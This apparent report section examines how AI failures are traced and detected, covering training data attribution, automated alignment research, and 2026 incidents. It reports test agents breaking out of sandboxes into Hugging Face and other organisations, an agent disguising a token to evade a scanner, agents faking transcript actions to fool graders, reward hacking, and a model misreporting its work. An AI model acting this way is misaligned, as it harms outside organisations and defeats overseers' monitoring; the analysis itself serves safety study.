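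A learned behaviour may still have a source that engineers can edit, such as a reward signal or training examples. The edit affects only models trained after it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one case from symptom to source.

Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, staff measured its verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The increase didn't seem alarming, so they moved on. After GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more frequent, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

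Those two figures are like the finding that one driver was on 96% of the failing Windows machines, except that here the comparison group is known. Responses with the Nerdy setting averaged about 78 times as many mentions of the creatures as other responses. OpenAI then compared how its reward signals had scored answers to the same task with and without the creatures. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to answers without that personality, probably in part because later training reused answers that the models had written.

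OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, that told the model to avoid the habit.

Finding the cause took about four months from the first count, even though this failure was unusually easy to study because software can search every answer for the word "goblin". Most learned failures have no such marker. Flattery, for example, can appear in any words and has to be distinguished from deserved praise.

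### Tracing a behaviour to training data

Training data attribution is meant to identify the examples that caused a learned behaviour, much as a stack trace helps locate the cause of a crash. The ideal test would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Testing each of 100,000 examples this way would mean training 100,000 models, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls such methods computationally infeasible for modern language models. It proposes an estimate that requires less computation and is based on the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text.

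Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, applied a method of this type to OLMo 2, an open model. They studied a stage of training in which the model learns to favour whichever of two answers is marked as better. This training had taught OLMo 2 to comply with dangerous requests if the user added harmless formatting instructions, a behaviour nobody had planted.

They represented the behaviour and each training pair as directions of change in the model's activations, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the behaviour's. Then they tested the ranking by retraining the model. Removing the top-ranked pairs cut the behaviour by 63%, and switching which answer was marked as better cut it by 78%. This is strong evidence that those pairs contributed, but 22% to 37% of the behaviour remained, whereas the added check in SaveDocument stops every crash from that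 bug.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. Filtering the examples by their estimated influence could make the effect much stronger or weaker. The estimates worked best on the model that had produced them and only partly carried over to others, so a maker might have to repeat the analysis for every new model. A simple score for how harmful each example looked also identified influential examples, so the more elaborate method may not always be worth using.

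*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tested several ways to stop a model from learning unwanted traits planted in a small part of its training data. Most methods worked fairly consistently, but filtering out the offending words was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits. Flattery is probably such a trait, particularly if it came from a combination of changes, as OpenAI thinks.

Tracing therefore works reasonably well when a company already knows the behaviour, can test for it, has the training data and can afford to retrain. These experiments cover the later stages of training, which use data chosen to shape the model's behaviour. Tracing a behaviour to the much larger body of text that a model learns from first is harder.

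### No crash curve yet

Ranking causes is useful when a few of them account for most of the failures. Nobody seems to have published a study that traced a large sample of AI system failures to their causes and counted the failures from each.

The closest comparison is the count by Potts and Sudhof, which is skewed. Three of their eight groups were each larger than the whole set of 7,632 visible failures, while the group for failures with no recognisable pattern had 10 conversations. But any sorting of failures into eight broad kinds is likely to have a few large groups, and eight kinds of symptom can't test a claim like Microsoft's that 1% of the bugs caused half of the errors. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) also sorts failures by kind, such as an agent doing more than the user asked.

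In both Anthropic cases, three causes produced what looked like one decline, so symptoms can be misleading. For learned behaviour, it is unclear what counts as one cause. OpenAI blamed the flattery on several changes in combination, which might count as one cause or as four. Until somebody settles how to count causes and counts them, a maker cannot assume that fixing the largest group of complaints will remove a large share of the failures.

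### Automating the repair

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can find a training method that reduces a learned failure once a company has identified it and can measure it. They had published the study in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the new title is more accurate. "Alignment" means that a model behaves as its makers intend. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had reported an agent of this type in March, in *A3*. They tried it on sycophancy, political bias and attempts to trick a model into harmful answers.

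The study covered ten failures:

| Failure | Behaviour tested |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, stating something it "knows" to be false |
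| Hallucination | Making claims that the source provided does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfying the measure of success instead of the user's aim |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it for all five to see. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checked their code before it ran.

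The score is based on the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model scores 0.6 on a test before training and 0.9 after, and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. For two tests with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. A method that improves the score on one test and leaves another unchanged has a geometric mean of zero. Methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were disqualified.

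Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Results for all ten failures also improved on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in Petri, an automated audit in which a model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. When the agents had only one test to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests. Relying on a single measure of success encourages this weakness, which the kernel-repair agents also showed when they suppressed a crash without fixing the bug.

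Twenty-eight researchers experienced in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

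A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Other agents had imitated the format of the tests in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged methods was among the best ones the study reports. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which might reveal less if future agents tried to hide what they were doing.

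In a further experiment, closer to real deployment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the released model. The score came from Petri, which the agent had also used to improve its method, so the audit was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures, not alignment in general.

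They also did not test whether the gains survive further training on other tasks, or whether the methods damaged abilities outside the three they checked. The main limitation is that every failure already had several tests. A rare failure, or one that first appears in a new model, has none, so the agents would have nothing to improve.

Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. It would do the job of a reproducer in kernel repair. Sycophancy is now one of the ten failures with several tests. When OpenAI released its update in April 2025, however, its approval process had no test for sycophancy, and users found the problem first.

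## How unauthorised actions by AI agents came to light in 2026

When ChatGPT or Claude gives a bad answer, the user can see it. But an AI agent, a model that takes actions with tools over many steps, can do something its developer never authorised on somebody else's computer. The developer and the computer's owner might both miss it. Four cases from 2026 show how long it can take before anybody notices.

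### The cases and their delays

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Agents running on those models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 that went on to join the attack.

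On June 18, an AI agent took an unauthorised action on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's developer learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

Anthropic found that three of its Claude models had each entered the real systems of an outside organisation during hacking tests, the earliest in April. In the fourth case, an OpenAI model posted its work to a public page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, despite instructions to post only to an internal chat.

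| Case | Began | Developer knew | Delay | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days | July 20 |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | August | 44 to 74 days | September 10 |
| Anthropic's tests | April (earliest) | July 24 | 85 to 114 days | July 27 |
| Upload to GitHub | Undated | Undated | Unknown | Already public |

The ranges appear where only the month is public. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, while the shortest known delay here is nine days. Nearly all of the delay at OpenAI and Anthropic came before anyone there knew there was something to stop, rather than from slow repairs. OpenAI began shutting down its tests within hours of the alert that started its investigation, and Anthropic suspended its tests on the first day of its review.

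### Alarms that staff read and set aside

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI lists them in its technical report on the incident:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on an internal server, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious traffic inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and the people on call advised that the run could continue.
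- On July 5, after heavy use by agents had made the server unavailable, another alert led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, closed the holes they had found and resumed the hacking tests on July 7.
- On July 8, agents set up a new message board. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13.
- On July 19, the security tool flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's own systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service.

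Each warning reached a person, but as late as the rebuild in early July, the people in charge of incident response either did not know about the message board or did not see what it meant. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. It does not explain why the June run continued. One likely reason is that the test consisted of hacking, so suspicious traffic looked like part of it.

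Automatic grouping might have helped. The May sighting, the June alert and the July outage all involved agents using the same server to talk to one another, but at OpenAI each went to whoever was handling it at the time. A system like WER would have put all three in one bucket, and its count would have been growing for six weeks.

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself through a combination of warnings in its security software, which uses a language model to sort them. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company said it had closed the security holes and reported the matter to law enforcement, but did not know which model had powered the attack. It had records of over 17,000 events but could not trace them to a developer. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack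 had affected OpenAI's data.

The two investigations connected on July 20, when OpenAI reported the credentials it had found and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server. Like a bucket label in crash reporting, the credentials showed that the two sets of evidence came from one event. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted, which fits these dates.

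The agents triggered the July 19 alert through separate actions against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says these actions contributed nothing to the attack on Hugging Face. Without them, OpenAI would probably have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face's investigators contacted it.

### Would a better monitor have caught it?

The agents left a lot of readable evidence. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The first message on the new board appeared about 60 hours before the agents first obtained a secret from Hugging Face's server.

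OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, in which software checks a model's reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or escaping its limits. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible given the evidence, but the incident is a weak test because OpenAI studied it before building this version. OpenAI does not say how often the monitor raises false alarms.

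The change in how staff must respond to an alert may matter more. Under the new rule, teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June the run continued by default. On July 19, the first attempts to stop the tests came five and a half hours after the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents read 956 stored secrets in that time, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert.

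A crash can accidentally damage the software that reports it, as sometimes happened with Firefox. Agents may interfere with the evidence because doing so helps them finish a task. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, which they expected an automatic scorer to read. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained at least one successfully faked action, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. Both findings can be true if those logs were separate from the transcripts. However, the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and had not set out to confirm its claims.

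### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic found its cases in records it already had. OpenAI first disclosed its incident on July 21, in a post that did not yet include a full account (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic says this prompted a large review of its own hacking tests. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the company began reading transcripts on July 23, had identified all three incidents by July 24 and notified the organisations on July 27. It published its findings on July 30.

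The search therefore took about two days, after a delay of up to 16 weeks. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, places the incidents between April and July, so the delay may have been much shorter for the latest ones.

Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs. If each incident occupied one run, about one run in 47,000 contained an incident. Staff reading 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 2% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewers found the incidents because they searched specifically for signs that models had been able to reach the internet from environments that should have been closed, as described in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models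 hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

The same figures show why continuous monitoring is difficult. A monitor that caught all three incidents but wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000 would raise about 144 alerts, of which 141 would be false. A reviewer who found nothing in the first fifty might well stop reading carefully. WER avoids this problem because it reports crashes that have certainly happened, and only their causes are uncertain.

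### An upload that anybody could see

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the fourth case. A model built to work alone for very long periods was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's rules called for results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to stop it and posted them there.

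OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. One of them was Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model, which credited the source.

OpenAI does not say who noticed or when. It attributes the discovery to the model's limited, monitored use inside the company, and says it paused access after this and similar incidents. In one of them, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and described this in its comments to the user. The scanner had given an automatic signal by blocking the first attempt, but it checked each action separately.

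The replacement monitor reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small number of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The model does not always misbehave in the same way when a session is replayed, though, so a replay without an alert may have contained no misbehaviour.

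On July 20, the same day it connected its other agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. The statement covers only detected failures of the model that had returned to limited use.

### Code, configuration or learned behaviour

Anthropic blamed a configuration error. Its models were supposed to attack invented targets in a closed environment, but the environment was open to the internet. The error explains how the models reached real systems and can be fixed in an afternoon, but it does not fully explain what they did there. Mexico Business News reports that all three models mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation, but Paganini writes that they behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. The models also had different scenarios, so it is unclear from the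 published facts how much of the difference came from training.

The GitHub upload had a cause in each category. The model had two conflicting sets of instructions, the restrictions had a gap, and the model kept trying where earlier models had given up. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. It trained the new model to remember them and reports that the model then followed its instructions for longer.

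For Hugging Face, OpenAI names flaws in other companies' software, credentials that many test environments shared, and habits the models had picked up in training. It also identified an unintended feature of the test. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some were probably impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of those the agents discussed on the board:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

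An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. Removing the unsolved tasks would probably have prevented most of the activity, much as fixing the largest bucket removes a large share of crashes. But the tasks only triggered the activity, and customers also give agents impossible tasks and cannot be expected to remove them first.

To find out why the agents reacted as they did, OpenAI reviewed records of the models' training. It found that agents had repeatedly earned rewards for solving tasks in ways their designers had not intended. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents tried to explore and exploit the surrounding systems more often as training went on. The more serious kinds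 of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common, although the overall rate of such communication stayed about the same.

This is useful evidence about where the habit came from, but it comes only from the developer and shows a rise during training without showing which rewards caused it. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent root-cause investigations into whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned remedies would reliably address it. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without the suspect tasks, as Xiao and Aranguri did on a small scale with OLMo 2.

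In a new version of the test, OpenAI gave the models the same instructions and tools that it provides to ChatGPT's customers, and they attacked systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often. The original test conditions therefore made the behaviour far more common than customers would see, though enough agents would still cause many incidents even at the lower rate.

### The cases that nobody has found

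These four cases are known because someone noticed them at a company that then disclosed them, so they are not a representative sample of what agents did in 2026. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

Victims are an unreliable source of reports. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations that Claude models entered had not noticed. Hugging Face did notice, but it runs an AI platform and had software looking for this kind of activity. If Anthropic had waited for complaints, it would have heard from at most one of the three organisations, and that one might not have known whom to contact.

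The delays in the table are also probably too short to be typical, because a delay can be measured only once an incident has come to light. An incident from July 2026 that comes to light in 2028 will have a delay of about two years, but it is missing from the table today. Because some incidents remain undiscovered, one disclosure can lead to several more. Anthropic's cases surfaced because OpenAI's did, and other developers with no known incidents may not have searched their records as thoroughly.

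### Reporting by law

AI agents send no automatic reports of unauthorised actions to anyone outside the company that runs them, so lawmakers have begun to require people to report these actions. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reports on the general-purpose models.

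| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with a model's parameters or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days from becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure |
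| AI Act, most capable models | Serious incidents of the same kinds | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |

SB 53's triggers are narrow. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. None of the four cases is reported to have come close to that, and none is known to have injured anybody. The remaining trigger is deception. The Hugging Face agents did try to mislead the software that scored them, outside any test designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether they deceived "the developer". The developer also has to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

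The European code's category of serious cybersecurity breach fits the Hugging Face attack much better. If it applied, OpenAI would have had to file a first report by July 25, four days after its public disclosure. But the Act regulates models on the EU market, and the model that drove most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

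All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic took between 85 and 114 days to discover its earliest case and another six to publish it. A 15-day deadline would not have shortened either period. It could have led to an earlier report in the Medicare case, where the developer told the government between 10 and 40 days after finding out. A law could shorten the time to discovery only by requiring developers to look for incidents, for instance by reviewing the records of their agents' actions every month.

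The arrangement resembles the support line Microsoft relied on before automatic crash reports, because a person has to notice each failure and decide to report it. The legal version is better in some respects, since the duty falls on the developer, which has the transcripts, instead of on a customer, and a public authority can compare reports from rival companies. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents and provides for anonymised annual summaries.

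It is worse in another respect, because the laws ask only for the gravest incidents, whereas Microsoft's support staff heard about trivial crashes as well as serious ones and so could spot the common ones. OpenAI's first sightings in May harmed nobody and would have met none of SB 53's injury or catastrophe triggers, but a pattern could have emerged from them. Aviation authorities deal with this by collecting reports of near misses as well as accidents. An equivalent rule for AI agents would cover any action that crossed a boundary the developer had set, whether or not it did damage, and software could file most of those reports without anyone first judging how serious they were.

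## Whether the gravest AI failures would be frequent, visible and traceable

Collecting near misses prevents disasters only if the disasters have the same causes as the near misses. Some writers on AI risk doubt that this would hold for the gravest AI failures, those that cause vast, irreversible harm. They argue that such a failure might come without warning or leave nobody able to repair anything.

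### What trial and error would miss

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made one version of the argument in 2022. Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* reasons in four steps:

1. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, and change it until it works.
2. If this works for AI, people will see the problems and can probably fix them, so humanity probably survives.
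3. If AI does cause a catastrophe, the likeliest reason is that some part of this process failed.
4. People who want to reduce the risk should therefore concentrate on problems that trial and error would miss.

The third step concerns what a catastrophe would look like if one happened, not how likely one is. Similarly, the bugs left in a finished program are the ones its testers missed, but knowing this isn't enough to work out how many are left.

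One of Wentworth's examples of how the process can fail resembles crash reporting. A software company pays its developers for changes that reduce the number of errors on a manager's dashboard. The developers find it easier to remove the error messages than to fix the errors, so the program begins to fail silently, and the manager sees fewer errors even though customers are no better off.

Wentworth thinks that training a model on people's ratings of its answers corrects some mistakes but favours others that raters systematically overlook, even if the model is too weak to plan deception. The flattery that ChatGPT's users rated highly in 2025 is a mild example.

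Notepaper's programmers would find it harder to hide an ordinary crash, because Windows detects it. Training on ratings has no such outside detector unless the developer keeps one that isn't used in training.

A failure can also go unseen because nobody thinks to look for it. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works, and its owner publishes the plans without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but no laboratory test of ordinary length would have revealed the damage it did to people over decades.

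### Getting it right the first time

Other writers stress that some failures leave no second chance. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, starts from the moment when AI systems first become able to kill or disempower all humans if they try, an ability he calls a decisive strategic advantage. An attempt before that moment would fail and people could learn from it, but afterward their safety depends on whether the systems try.

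Carlsmith describes four ways in which AI systems could reach that position.

| What would be enough to disempower humanity | Prospects of preventing it, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|
| One AI system acting alone | Worth working towards, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
| Several systems acting together | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
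| Many systems seeking power within a short time, without coordinating | Harder still, because stopping them from communicating would not be enough |
| Many systems seeking power over a long time, without coordinating | Easier than when the time is short, because people can correct each case as it arises |

The repair loop is most likely to work when escape attempts are spread over a long time. If one system escapes from its developer's control in January and another in July, people have six months to recover from the first escape and learn how it happened. They would have much less time for this if the escapes were days apart.

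Carlsmith also argues that having only one chance is not alarming in itself. Anyone who sips from a bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. People have also succeeded at hard things the first time, as when they landed on the Moon after practising in less dangerous settings that were similar enough to the real one. For Carlsmith, much of the concern depends on whether weaker AI systems can provide that kind of practice.

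Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, thinks that practice may teach a great deal and still not enough. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) draws on failures in space flight and war:

- NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA lost it for good.
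- NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likeliest cause is that fuel vapours leaked during 11 months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. A test on Earth would not have reproduced those conditions.
- France built the Maginot Line using the lessons of the First World War. It judged that a German army would need at least three days to cross the Ardennes forest, long enough to bring up troops. The Germans crossed faster than France could respond, and France fell.

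Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Lawfare, they are worried about a future system smarter than humanity collectively, not about any existing one. They propose suspending all efforts to make machines think.

These examples show that careful people can learn from earlier attempts and still fail at the next one. They don't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose failures, just as Carlsmith chose a success. Germany's attack through the Ardennes was also a single try, and it succeeded.

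The Viking case is the most useful for judging a repair loop because the fault destroyed the means of repair. Crash reporters sometimes fail during the crash they are meant to report, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the security tool monitoring them.

### Whether milder failures would come first

Carlsmith points out that people can learn from any failure short of the worst one, for example by catching an AI system in a failed attempt to take over. If grave failures have milder and more frequent forms with the same cause, fixing the mild ones also prevents the grave ones. The Hugging Face attack fits this pattern, since agents had been using an improvised message board for weeks before it. But OpenAI's staff had seen the board and the attack still happened, so noticing a milder failure does not guarantee that the grave one will be prevented.

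The milder failures give more protection when people notice more of them. Suppose one incident in 1,000 is grave, and the developer must notice ten incidents before it can find and repair the cause. If N incidents happen before the repair, the chance that at least one is grave is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ᴺ.

| Share of incidents noticed | Incidents before the repair | Chance that at least one is grave |
|---|---|---|
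| 100% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 63% |

Early warning therefore depends on good detection. The calculation also assumes that repairing the mild form of a failure will stop the grave form. Even ten reports of a learned behaviour may not lead engineers to anything they can change with confidence.

Some grave failures may have no mild form. A system that seeks power only when it expects to succeed would behave well until then. Its record would be clean, as the CrowdStrike driver's was, because the conditions that cause the failure would not yet have arisen.

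### Whether release in stages would expose them

AI companies try to learn from small failures by releasing models gradually. OpenAI's *Safety at every step* describes safety as ongoing work that draws on feedback from real use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by the public, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of the closed environment so that engineers can find its gaps.

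Testing for frequent faults clearly worked in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, internal tests had found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both faults were frequent enough for testers to measure before the model reached users.

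But a staged release limits harm only at the later stages. Tests, not products, harmed Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic's models entered. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

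After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began applying the same gradual approach to training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied how smaller ones behaved. This can reveal faults that also occur in smaller runs, but not those that first appear at the larger scale.

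### Whether harm would spread slowly enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a different reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and people adapt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would give society time to notice harm and become better able to withstand it.

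The total harm a product does before it is fixed depends on how fast it spreads and how long the harm takes to show. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about the speed of spread. Leaded petrol spread over years, but its harm was so hard to see that people kept using it for decades. Slow harm gives more time for correction only if somebody is measuring it.

Some AI products already spread quickly. OpenAI's flattering update reached all of ChatGPT's users in two days, and autonomous agents can reach an outside company before anyone there has decided to adopt them. Adoption across the whole economy may still be slow, because hospitals, banks and governments may take a long time to hand over important decisions. But a developer can't rely on slow adoption to limit the damage from its own systems.

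### What a flattened crash curve leaves behind

Pessimists can accept all these replies and still object that repairs remove only the failures people see. The crash curve allows a numerical test of this objection.

Suppose a program has 100 failures a day, of which 95 produce reports and 5 are silent. Programmers fix the reported bugs in order of size, and the bugs are skewed as in the earlier illustration with 10,000 bugs. For the last column, suppose also that a tenth of the failures that disappear from reports still happen silently, as when a repair suppresses a crash without fixing the bug.

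| Bugs fixed | Reported failures per day | Silent failures, if every repair works | Silent failures, if a tenth only go silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 5 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 7 | 5 | 14 |

If every repair works, total failures fall from 100 a day to about 12. Fixing the visible failures was well worth doing, though silent failures now make up 43% of the remainder. If a tenth of the apparently repaired failures have only gone silent, total failures fall by 80%, and two-thirds of those that remain are silent. The maker would see reports fall by the same 93% in both cases.

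Fixing reported failures helps much less if most failures are silent. In the chatbot conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, users gave no overt sign of 79% of the failures. Fixing 93% of the other 21% would eliminate only about 20% of all failures. However, the newer models in that study failed far less often overall, so general improvements to a model can reduce failures that nobody has reported.

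The objection is stronger if silent failures do more harm. If each silent failure in the table does 100 times as much harm as a reported one, fixing 5,000 bugs reduces total harm by only 15%, even if every repair works. A flat curve is therefore good evidence that the frequent, visible failures are gone, but almost no evidence about rare, silent ones. Nobody has the data to fill in such a table for the gravest AI failures.

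### Forecasting a behaviour too rare to see in tests

Rarity is the easiest of these obstacles to measure, but an answer that appears once in a million queries will almost never turn up in pre-release testing.

Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to predict such answers in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. (This is a different Jones from the one who writes Shape of Code.) It works roughly like this:

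1. Take a sample of the queries that users are likely to send.
2. For each query, estimate the chance that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is one particular answer, multiplying the model's probabilities for each token gives the chance directly, however small it is.
3. Look at the queries with the highest chances. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record, predicts how the highest value grows as the sample grows.
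4. Extend that pattern to the number of queries expected after release.

If each query's chance of producing a failure is written as 1 in 10ᶻ, the worst query's z shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the worst has a z of 4, and one in ten has a z of 6 or less. A hundredfold increase in queries, from 10 to 1,000, therefore multiplies the worst query's z by 4/6, or two-thirds.

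| Number of queries | z of the worst query | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (the test) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
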